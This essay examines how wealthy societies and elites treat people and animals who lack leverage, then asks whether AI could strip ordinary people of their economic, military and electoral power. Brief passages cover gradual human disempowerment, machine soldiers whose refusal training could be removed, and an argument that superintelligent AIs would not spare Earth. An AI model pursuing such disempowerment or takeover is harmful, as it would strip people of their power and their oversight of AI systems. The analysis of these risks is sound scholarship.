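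Japan sterilised about 25,000 people under a law in force from 1948 to 1996, some 16,500 of them without consent. Government guidelines allowed doctors to use restraints, anaesthesia or deception. In 2019 parliament offered survivors 3.2 million yen each, but many continued to sue. Lower courts had often rejected such claims because the operations had taken place more than twenty years earlier. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the law had been unconstitutional from the start and that the government could not use the delay to escape liability. Parliament then raised the payment to 15 million yen, about 100,000 dollars, with 5 million for spouses.

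Denmark's most recent case began in 1966, when Danish doctors started fitting contraceptive coils in Greenlandic women and girls to lower the birth rate, often without telling them. *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* (Baker, 2026) reports that the practice affected roughly 4,000 people up to 1991, some as young as 12. A coil is removable, so this was not sterilisation, but some women suffered infections that left them infertile.

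Denmark's prime minister apologised in 2025, and on 27 August 2026 parliament approved compensation by a large majority, according to All Things Nordic's *Denmark Approved Compensation for Greenlandic Women Subjected to Contraception Without Consent* (2026). Each woman can receive about 64,000 Canadian dollars (roughly €40,000). Conscience probably played a part, since Danish journalists had exposed the campaign in 2022 and few Danish voters stood to gain. But 143 of the women had sued the state, and Donald Trump's attempts to acquire Greenland had given Denmark a pressing reason to keep Greenlanders' goodwill. Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, one of Greenland's two members of the Danish parliament, complained that women had died in the year between the apology and the vote.

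## How do rich societies now treat those who can offer or threaten nothing?

Governments now apologise for having sterilised people, and an optimist can take this as a sign that values improve as societies grow richer. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued from the 1970s that people care most about whatever was scarce when they were young. People who grew up hungry or afraid go on valuing income and order, while those who took survival for granted care more about freedom and tolerance. Adults seldom change their basic values, so a country's values shift mainly as older generations die.

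Inglehart tested this by asking people to choose two goals for their country from a list of four. He called people materialists if they chose keeping order and fighting rising prices, and postmaterialists if they chose free speech and giving people more say in government. In six western European countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one around 1970, but the two groups were roughly equal by 2000. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Christian Welzel used surveys from some 80 countries to show that people in richer countries were also more likely to trust others, accept homosexuality and support equality for women.

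These surveys can't show much about elites, because a sample of one or two thousand people contains almost none of them. They also record opinions, and a respondent can approve of a gay neighbour without giving anything up. In Inglehart and Welzel's theory, richer and better-educated citizens demand rights, and elites respect those rights because of that pressure, not because they become generous by themselves. So even if the theory is right, elites' respect for rights depends partly on citizens' leverage.

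The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising incomes matter more than high ones, because societies stay generous only while most people's incomes keep growing. People judge their standard of living against both their own past and their neighbours, a habit Hume had used to argue that riches do not end greed. A family whose income has grown from $40,000 to $50,000 can feel well off even if the neighbours earn $60,000. If its income stays at $50,000 for years, it can compare itself only with the neighbours, and it resents anyone who seems to be catching up.

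The United States passed its main civil rights laws and created Medicare during the boom of the 1960s, and its politics became less generous after wages stagnated in the 1970s. But Friedman acknowledged that the New Deal, which came during the Depression, was an exception, and there are others. Between 1898 and 1902, when the economy was growing again, Louisiana, Alabama and Virginia rewrote their constitutions to stop Black men from voting. England also cut poor relief while incomes rose. Friedman's theory also concerns the mood of ordinary voters, so it doesn't predict how an elite would behave if its own income soared.

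### Are rich people less kind?

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies in which better-off people behaved worse than others. Observers at a Californian junction rated the status of 274 cars from one to five by make, age and appearance, and recorded which drivers cut in front of others. At a crossing, they recorded whether 152 drivers stopped for a pedestrian. Drivers of higher-status cars broke the rules more often in both places, but the top category contained only 27 cars at the junction and 13 at the crossing.

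In another of the studies, participants compared themselves with people at either the top or the bottom of society. The experimenter then offered them sweets from a jar meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Those led to feel superior took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60.

Most attempts to repeat these studies have failed to reproduce their results. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (Jung and colleagues, 2023) repeated both driving studies and found no link between status and bad behaviour. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) repeated a questionnaire about misconduct at work four times. Better-off people never reported a greater willingness to misbehave, and in one sample they reported less.

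Batruch, Sommet and Autin surveyed 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India for *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025). In an imaginary job negotiation, higher-class people were slightly less likely to deceive the other side in every country except Switzerland, where there was no clear difference. But they also scored higher on narcissism and entitlement in the same three countries.

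Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided relying on self-reports by running a field experiment in a Dutch city. They deliberately misdelivered letters to 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor households, with an average of about €27,000. Each semi-transparent envelope showed a grandfather's postcard to his grandson, along with either a banknote or a transfer card that only the grandson could use.

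| Contents of the letter | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| All letters | 81% | 38% |

Poor households returned fewer letters the more weeks had passed since payday, which suggests that financial pressure explains part of the gap. After adjusting for this pressure and for distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found that rich households were 31 percentage points more likely to return a card. Keeping the banknote would have been a small theft, so the result supports the idea that people who have enough take less. But €20 means little to a millionaire, and returning a letter took only about three minutes.

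*Giving behavior of millionaires* is even more encouraging. People with at least €1 million in the bank could share money with someone on a low income, and they gave more when the recipient was powerless than when the recipient could punish an unfair offer. If their giving depended on the recipient's leverage, we would expect the opposite. Again, the sums were trivial for people that rich, and they knew they were in a study. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) summarises 471 studies of 2.34 million people and finds that higher classes were slightly more helpful overall. But in the few studies that compared public and private behaviour, they were not more helpful in private.

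Future elites seem less willing to help when helping is expensive. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, asked 271 business students at Cornell, an elite American university, to divide $6 between pairs of workers. When a coin toss decided the winner, the students' choices were equivalent to giving the winner about $4.30 and the loser $1.70, while ordinary Americans in similar experiments gave about $3.90 and $2.10. The students allowed much more inequality when the loser gained only 50 cents for each dollar they took from the winner, whereas ordinary Americans hardly respond to such costs.

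The students were spending other people's money, so the experiment measures their idea of fairness rather than their generosity. Still, the results as a whole give little reason to think wealth makes people cruel. They don't show how willing rich people are to make substantial sacrifices for strangers.

### The foreign poor

Foreign aid is a larger test, because a sick child in Malawi can't vote in the countries that pay for her medicine. Official aid consists of grants and cheap loans for the development and welfare of poorer countries. It excludes military aid, as Our World in Data's *Foreign aid given as a share of national income* explains.

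| Year | Official aid as share of donors' national income |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.51% |
| 1980 | 0.35% |
| 2000 | 0.22% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
| 2025 | 0.26% |
| 2026 (projected) | 0.23% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

The first three figures come from the OECD's historical records, and the 2024 figure comes from an OECD announcement (2026). The measure changed in 2018, so small differences mean little. The donors are several times richer per person than in 1960, but they give about half as large a share of their income. As a share of income, Britain's estimated losses from ending slavery and the slave trade were almost seven times as large as the donors' aid in 2025.

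Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Private donations add to government aid, with Americans giving roughly $35 billion to international causes in 2024, or about 0.12 percent of national income.

Even these small shares overstate what goes to people with no leverage. Donors spent 13 percent of official aid in 2025 on refugees inside their own countries. Together with the EU's institutions, they gave Ukraine $44.9 billion, compared with $29.2 billion for all of sub-Saharan Africa. Ukraine badly needed the money, but donors also gave it to help hold back Russia. The least developed countries received $28.1 billion directly, about four cents for every $100 of donors' income, although they also got help through bodies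 such as the World Bank.

Rich countries have often given more aid to countries that were useful to them. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent when it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, where its vote was useful to the United States. Aid also fell for several years after the Cold War, when rich countries had less reason to compete for allies.

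HIV treatment is the best evidence of generosity. President George W. Bush started an American programme called PEPFAR in 2003, when very few Africans with HIV could get the drugs that would keep them alive. By 2024 it was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people. In 2012, Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared adult deaths in nine African countries where the programme concentrated its money with those in 18 others, and estimated that it had prevented about 740,000 deaths by 2008. The US government credits it with saving some 25 million lives.

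PEPFAR's supporters included AIDS activists and evangelical Christians, few of whom stood to gain anything. American officials also worried that the epidemic would destabilise African states, but that concern alone can hardly explain such a large medical programme. PEPFAR cost about $7 billion a year, or between two and three cents for every $100 of American income. For two decades, the United States showed that a rich society can save millions of powerless people at very little cost.

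In January 2025 President Donald Trump froze most American aid, and his government closed the main aid agency, USAID, that July. Total official aid from the main donors fell by 23.1 percent in 2025 after inflation, the largest drop on record. American aid fell by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the decline, but Germany, France, Britain and Japan also made cuts. *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* (DeSilver, 2026) uses a broader count and puts American aid in the 2025 fiscal year at $47.3 billion, its lowest level in more than two decades after inflation.

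The number of resulting deaths is uncertain. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development estimated in March 2025 that American aid had been saving about 3.3 million lives a year, half of them through HIV treatment. In *The Lancet* that summer, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected that the cuts could cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030. They extrapolated from past links between USAID funding and death rates, and assumed that nobody would replace the money. The number could be much lower if poor countries' governments keep the most effective programmes going, but even a small fraction of 14 million deaths would be a catastrophe.

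The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that aid will fall by another 6.9 percent in 2026. It also projects that direct aid for health will be 29 to 46 percent lower than in 2024, and that spending on malaria control could fall by almost 60 percent. Aid would grow by 1.4 percent if donors kept giving the same share of income as in 2025, so they could afford to avoid these cuts. Friedman's theory does not explain the timing well either. Aid rose by 4 percent in 2020, when donors' economies shrank, and fell sharply in 2025, when their economies grew.

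An optimist can blame cuts to foreign aid on ignorance. In a 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took up 26 percent of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1 percent. Aid recipients also had some influential allies. In July 2025 senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the US global HIV program, from a larger package of cuts.

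But in February that year the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. A few months later it restored the winter fuel payment to most pensioners, who, unlike the recipients of foreign aid, could vote in British elections.

Withdrawing aid is neglect rather than predation, and rich states have largely given up the forced labour and land seizures of the colonial period. Poor foreigners are more exposed to predation when they work in a rich country. In Qatar, one of the world's richest countries, migrants make up most of the workforce. Until reforms in 2020, they could not change jobs without their employer's permission, and many employers illegally kept their passports. The country's wealth did not stop employers from using this power over people who had no vote and little chance of finding other work.

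### People with severe disabilities

Rich countries treat their own most dependent citizens far better. A person with a severe intellectual disability may never work, organise or vote, yet a government may spend more on her in a year than most workers earn. In England, full-time residential care often costs more than £1,500 a week. Medical care for disabled people has also improved. The median age at death of Americans with Down syndrome rose from 25 in 1983 to 49 in 1997, partly because surgeons became more willing to repair their hearts.

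The law has changed too. In 1975 Congress required public schools to educate disabled children, when about a million were not in school. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled for two women whom Georgia had kept in a psychiatric hospital after their doctors thought they could leave. It held that unnecessary confinement can be unlawful discrimination. More than 190 states and other parties have joined the 2006 United Nations disability convention, which promises disabled people the right to live in the community.

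Much of the pressure for these changes came from relatives. Judy Fryd, the mother of a disabled girl, founded the British charity now called Mencap in 1946, and German parents helped found a similar organisation, Lebenshilfe, in 1958. Pennsylvania parents sued in 1971 to get their children into school, and their victory helped bring about the 1975 law. The United States was already wealthy in the 1950s, but without this pressure it still kept disabled people in institutions.

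Parents of severely disabled children are too small a share of voters to have forced everyone else to pay such large sums, so other voters must have been fairly willing. They were willing partly out of self-interest, since anyone could have a disabled child or a serious accident. Sympathy probably also played a part, though the two motives are hard to separate. OECD countries spend about 2 percent of GDP on disability and sickness benefits, but most of this goes to people who once worked and can still vote.

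Support is weakest where nobody can easily demand it. American law requires Medicaid to pay for nursing homes but lets states limit most care at home, and in 2024 about 710,000 people were on waiting lists for home care. In 2011 a BBC reporter secretly filmed staff hitting and taunting patients at Winterbourne View, a private hospital in England for people with learning disabilities. The government promised that by 2014 it would move out anyone who did not need to be in such a hospital. A decade after that deadline, about 2,000 people with learning disabilities or autism were still in English mental health hospitals.

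The beatings and needless detention were predation, while the waiting lists are neglect. Some American laws also still permit sterilisation without consent. The National Women's Law Center found in 2022 that 31 states and Washington, D.C., allowed judges to order it for disabled people. A parent or guardian usually makes the request, so relatives can threaten disabled people as well as protect them.

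### Farmed animals

Farmed animals cannot strike or join a movement, and they have no relatives who vote. Almost every human belongs to the elite in relation to them. If the definition of predation covers the treatment of animals, farming is by far its largest form today.

Meat consumption has grown with income. Farmers slaughtered about 8 billion land animals in 1961 and now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, most of them chickens. Over the same period, China's meat supply rose from about 4 kilograms per person to more than 60. Consumption eventually levels off in the richest countries, and in Germany it fell from about 61 kilograms per person in 2018 to 53 in 2024. But Germans still eat several times as much meat as people in most poor countries.

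Growth also funded closer confinement of farm animals. Before the Second World War, most American hens lived in small flocks with access to the outdoors. Vitamin supplements, antibiotics and cheap buildings then made it profitable to keep thousands indoors, and by the 1990s nearly all American laying hens lived in cages. Breeding also made chickens grow much faster. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. After eight weeks, the 1957 chickens weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 chickens 4.2. Many fast-growing chickens have trouble walking.

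Like the rancher's cattle in Olson's comparison, these animals are valuable to their owners. But an owner can still profit from crowding them if the extra animals are worth more than the resulting illness and deaths cost.

Wealthy countries have also passed the strictest animal welfare laws. Since 2012, the European Union has banned bare battery cages, which gave each hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. Farmers may still use cages that have a nest and perches and give each hen 750 square centimetres. After 1.4 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, but it missed that date.

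In 2018, 63 percent of California voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals. By 2024, about 40 percent of American hens lived outside cages, up from about 4 percent in 2010, partly because campaigners had pressed supermarkets and restaurants to change suppliers.

These laws are unusually clear evidence of sympathy, because the people who voted for them gained little and had to pay more. Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that California's earlier cage rules raised egg prices by about 22 percent in their first two years. Animal welfare laws like these are also rare in poor countries, which supports the wealth explanation.

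But most of these laws make predation somewhat less painful without reducing it much. Donors worldwide give farmed-animal charities a few hundred million dollars a year, less than 0.001 percent of rich countries' income. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, so they can care a great deal about animals they know. In September 2022, 63 percent of voters in Switzerland, one of the world's richest countries, rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over 25 years.

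## Would AI remove the leverage that ordinary people have had?

Most people have far more leverage than a caged hen or a patient in a locked ward, because elites need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove that leverage. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that rulers and companies could stop gaining from helping people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody sets out to take it.

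### Why AI could make people less valuable to elites

Drago and Laine think states and companies look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies give their engineers free meals and do their laundry because rivals would otherwise hire them away.

If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies will stop hiring them. Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement", which begins with a freeze on junior hiring and moves up the ranks through waves of layoffs. Governments will then collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies, so spending on schools will bring in little tax revenue. People without wages will also have less to bargain with when governments cut that spending.

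Drago and Laine compare the effect AI could have on ordinary people's leverage to the effect of oil wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

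The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, began building clinics and schools while fighting a communist-backed rebellion. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take such concessions back, and that AI surveillance and drones could remove the threat of revolt. The comparison with oil may also be weaker than they suggest. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that relying more on oil did not generally make them less democratic.

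Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work, which earns about 60 percent of American national income. They argue that as AI takes over the work, people will have less money to spend and less power to refuse. Institutions will then follow their other incentives, and AI will help them do so more effectively. Trouble in one system can spread to the others, as when companies that profit from AI use the money to lobby against regulation.

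On this account the elite could lose control too. Ministers might still sign laws, but rely on AI to draft and explain them. It would then matter less whether the ministers were greedy or kind.

Both works predict neglect more clearly than predation. An elite has no reason to force people to work if machines work better, so AI would remove the main motive for slavery and serfdom. But people would still occupy land and use energy that elites might want. The Herero's usefulness as workers did not save them when German settlers wanted their land, and people whose labour nobody needed would have even less protection.

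### How much would a ruler spend on people?

A small model shows how sharply a ruler's spending could fall. Suppose he spends G on people's health and schooling, and they produce A√G. A measures how valuable their work is, and the square root means that each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. If he takes half of what they produce, he is left with

(A/2)√G − G

The derivative is A/(4√G) − 1. Setting it to zero gives √G = A/4, so the best level of spending for him is

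G = A²/16

| Value of people's work (A) | Public spending | People's output | Ruler's half | Ruler's gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

When A falls by 90 percent, from 40 to 4, spending falls by 99 percent. The ruler invests less in people because their work is worth less, and the lower investment makes them produce even less. Even if he earns a fortune from AI, that income doesn't change the level of G that is best for him, just as total output did not change the tax rate in Olson's model.

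The model includes only revenue. If people would overthrow the ruler unless he spent at least 30 on them, he would spend 30 rather than 1. He might also care about them. AI could make medicine and teaching so cheap that a much smaller budget would pay for better services. The value of human work may not fall by anywhere near 90 percent, because AI can raise the value of the tasks it can't do.

### Labour

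An employer can ignore a strike only if machines can do the strikers' jobs. AI can already do many computer tasks that take skilled people a long time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take such people. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task that models complete in half of their attempts is doubling about every 3.6 months. For public models, that length is now up to 27 hours on difficult tasks with checkable answers.

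AI models do worse at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's tasks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimated length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google.

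Employers have not replaced people with AI on a large scale. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites official figures showing that American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1 percent of their workers, and hired 5.4 million. New claims for unemployment benefit were near a record low in early November. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

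Young workers may be the exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, which is how Drago and Laine expected replacement to begin.

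But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) suggested that 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show, but it found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment that summer in the American government's monthly household survey. Both findings could be right, since a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one.

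Other evidence is just as mixed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. AI is a possible cause, but the trend might have ended anyway. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) covers 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce at companies that adopted AI, but mainly because those companies hired additional senior staff.

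Most workers therefore still have roughly the bargaining power they had before. Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs expect one more quiet year, and that one of them thinks AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of American workers. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger expects painful changes over years or decades but no lasting mass unemployment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by some point in 2027 an AI company would probably rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. Even if that forecast is right, nurses and electricians could remain hard to replace for some time, because their work is also physical.

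### Taxes

A government can safely ignore its people's prosperity only if it can fund itself without them, and most can't. In rich countries, about half of all tax revenue comes from income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages. Taxes on company profits brought in an average of 11.5 percent in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. They suggest watching for when governments depend on AI companies as much as Norway or Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

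The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood calculated how the tax base would shrink. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give their formula for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing wages:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 percent when owners of capital receive 40 percent of income and about 5 percent when they receive 95 percent.

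A government in that position would have to tax AI or run out of money. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected in the country where people use them, because technology companies can often move their profits to low-tax countries. They want such laws passed soon, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens.

The money governments collect from AI could replace lost wages, but people would then rely on the state for income, and the state would no longer need revenue from them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore warn that redistribution could give governments economic leverage over their citizens. The danger is real, but unemployed people would have even less power if governments collected nothing from AI.

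### Soldiers, police and revolt

Rulers need people to carry out their threats, and those people can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany. The government had assembled thousands of armed men, but they did not shoot, partly because the crowd was so large and local officials had no clear order from Berlin. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Rulers have long tried to make the people who serve them less likely to refuse orders, for instance by using outsiders, as the Congo's rubber companies did. Machines would have no ties to any village. Their designers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controlled the training could remove that restriction.

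To replace soldiers and police, AI would have to find, fight, arrest and guard opponents, using robots that need few human mechanics. Armies are still far from this. By 2025, drones were causing most casualties in Ukraine, but people piloted most of the drones, and both sides still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

AI can replace people in surveillance much sooner. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and even more informers to watch 16 million people. Software can now transcribe, translate and search recorded calls with a small fraction of that staff. But a government can know about discontent and still fail to prevent it. In November 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread through Chinese cities despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems. Police later traced many of the protesters, yet the government dropped most of its restrictions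 within weeks.

AI could raise the reward for a successful revolt but also make success impossible. If a small elite received nearly all of a country's income, people would gain more by seizing it, even after subtracting what the revolt would destroy, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model does. But they would gain nothing by revolting if the elite controlled machines that could defeat them. Such an elite might therefore take far more than any medieval king without having to fear its subjects.

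### Votes

The law gives people votes whether or not they work. Pensioners produce little for the market, but British pensioners recovered their winter fuel payment within a year of losing it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, predicts that people will keep this power and use it to regulate AI.

But a vote matters only if officials count it and soldiers let the winner govern. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900, after the state changed its constitution. Planters still depended on Black workers, so being useful did not protect those workers' votes. Pensioners are also safer than a whole population without work would be, because most officials and soldiers have parents who draw pensions and expect to draw one themselves.

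In South Korea, reluctant soldiers and police helped parliament overturn martial law. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Citizens blocked their way, and many soldiers carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited both the citizens' resistance and the half-hearted obedience of soldiers and police officers. If the troops had been obedient machines, they would probably have cleared the building.

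An elite could also keep elections but change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need majority approval and can pay to influence opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite moves society faster towards an even split, because a divided public is easier to tip either way. With two rival elites, division could rise or fall. The model only includes persuasion by elites, but campaigners can use the same tools. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that AI agents could draft policies and run campaigns for grassroots groups that can't afford staff, although richer groups may have better agents.

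### Could people keep their power without being needed?

Institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. Britain's hereditary peers could veto most laws until 1911, long after industry had overtaken farming, and most kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999. The welfare state also survived the decline of unions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study finding that countries already fairly democratic when they discovered oil escaped the usual damage to their institutions.

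These examples are encouraging, but none involves a population that had become useless to its rulers. Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The peers lost their veto after using it to block a budget that taxed the rich partly to pay for pensions. People who are expensive to support may find it harder to keep their privileges than people who only want a seat in Parliament.

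Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, points out that democracy is historically rare and arose under unusual conditions, which automation may remove. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and governments can resist economic incentives, but expect the incentives to prevail in the long run. In their example, a small class of charioteers could dominate ancient battlefields when weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and its use spread power and wealth more widely. That change took centuries, so it is little guide to how fast a modern democracy would decay.

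Rivalry within the elite may help ordinary people, because a politician or company boss who needs allies has to offer them something. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks managers will keep some staff they don't need, to have people to boss around, share blame with or rely on in office feuds. But an elite needs only a limited number of allies and subordinates. Russian magnates protected runaway peasants because they wanted their labour, and would have had no reason to compete for people who could not work. Competition between countries could make things worse, because a government that spends heavily on people it does not need may fall behind one that spends the money on AI and weapons.

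People could also live on what they own. If AI makes companies a hundred times more valuable, a family with $10,000 in shares will have $1 million. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) stresses that everyone has one brain, while ownership of capital is highly concentrated. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own almost nine-tenths of the shares, and the poorest half own about 1 percent. Wider ownership would help, as long as courts and police kept enforcing small shareholders' rights against much more powerful people.

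AI may also replace workers slowly or only in part. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which people will take a long time to build into their work. Narayanan expects checking and supervision to take up more of people's time as AI does more of the central tasks. Workers would keep their leverage as long as employers needed this supervision.

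Steady employment in 2026 doesn't show that workers will keep their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues give a simple projection, inspired by other economists' simulations, in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. We would expect steady employment in the early part of that projection, and also if AI is a normal technology.

Some workers have used the leverage they still have to protect their jobs. In October 2024, American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years. The following January they also won limits on automation in a contract that expires in September 2030.

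## Without leverage, would a little generosity from very rich elites be enough?

People who lost their leverage to AI might still live well if the elite became so rich that supporting them cost almost nothing. Scott Alexander raised this possibility on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, soon after Christmas 2024 in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. A year later, he joked in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, the worst case would be owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth.

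Alexander argues in *Open Thread 415* that a little generosity could be enough if the economy grows enough. If it grew a hundredfold, redistributing 1 percent of wealth would keep people with no savings as well off as they are now. If it grew a millionfold, 0.0001 percent would do. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so he expects enough to be redistributed. But the 25 percent depends on votes, and much of the 2 percent goes to churches, universities and hospitals that the donors use themselves.

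Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, made a similar calculation in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. If American billionaires spent 1 percent of their wealth on foreigners, that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before the gift reached $500,000 for each person on Earth. That is only 16 doublings, which would take just over five years if wealth doubled every four months.

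### How a small preference becomes a large gift

Suppose an elite controls all output, Y. It keeps c for itself, gives p to everyone else, and chooses the two amounts to maximise

log c + 0.01 log p

The logarithms mean that every doubling of income is worth the same. The 0.01 means that the elite cares about other people a hundredth as much as about itself. Moving one unit from c to p costs the elite 1/c in satisfaction and gains it 0.01/p. It stops giving when these are equal, at p = 0.01c. Since c + p = Y, the gift is

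p = (0.01 / 1.01) × Y

or 0.99 percent of output. The share stays the same however rich the elite becomes, but the amount grows with the economy. The table gives the size of the gift as a multiple of today's total output.

| Weight on other people | Economy at today's size | 100 times larger | 10,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

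If the world economy were a hundred times its current size, an elite that kept 99 percent of output and gave away the other 1 percent would be giving away about as much as the whole world produces now. Divided equally, that would be about $14,000 a year for each person, which is more than most people have today.

The same preferences can explain why rich people give so little now. If everyone else already earns a total of e, the elite gains from its first gift only when 0.01/e is greater than 1/Y, that is, when it is more than a hundred times richer than all of them combined. An optimist can therefore argue that present rates of giving are weak evidence of what a much richer elite would give.

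Alexander concedes that people whose jobs disappear early may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough. At 10 percent a year, about as fast as China grew in its boom years, hundredfold growth takes 48 years. After 24 years, a 1 percent gift would equal only a tenth of today's output.

### Does the elite care about everyone?

The bottom row of the table shows that no amount of growth helps people to whom the elite gives no weight. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) makes this point about AIs. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all that light would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth's share. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he will not give a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it.

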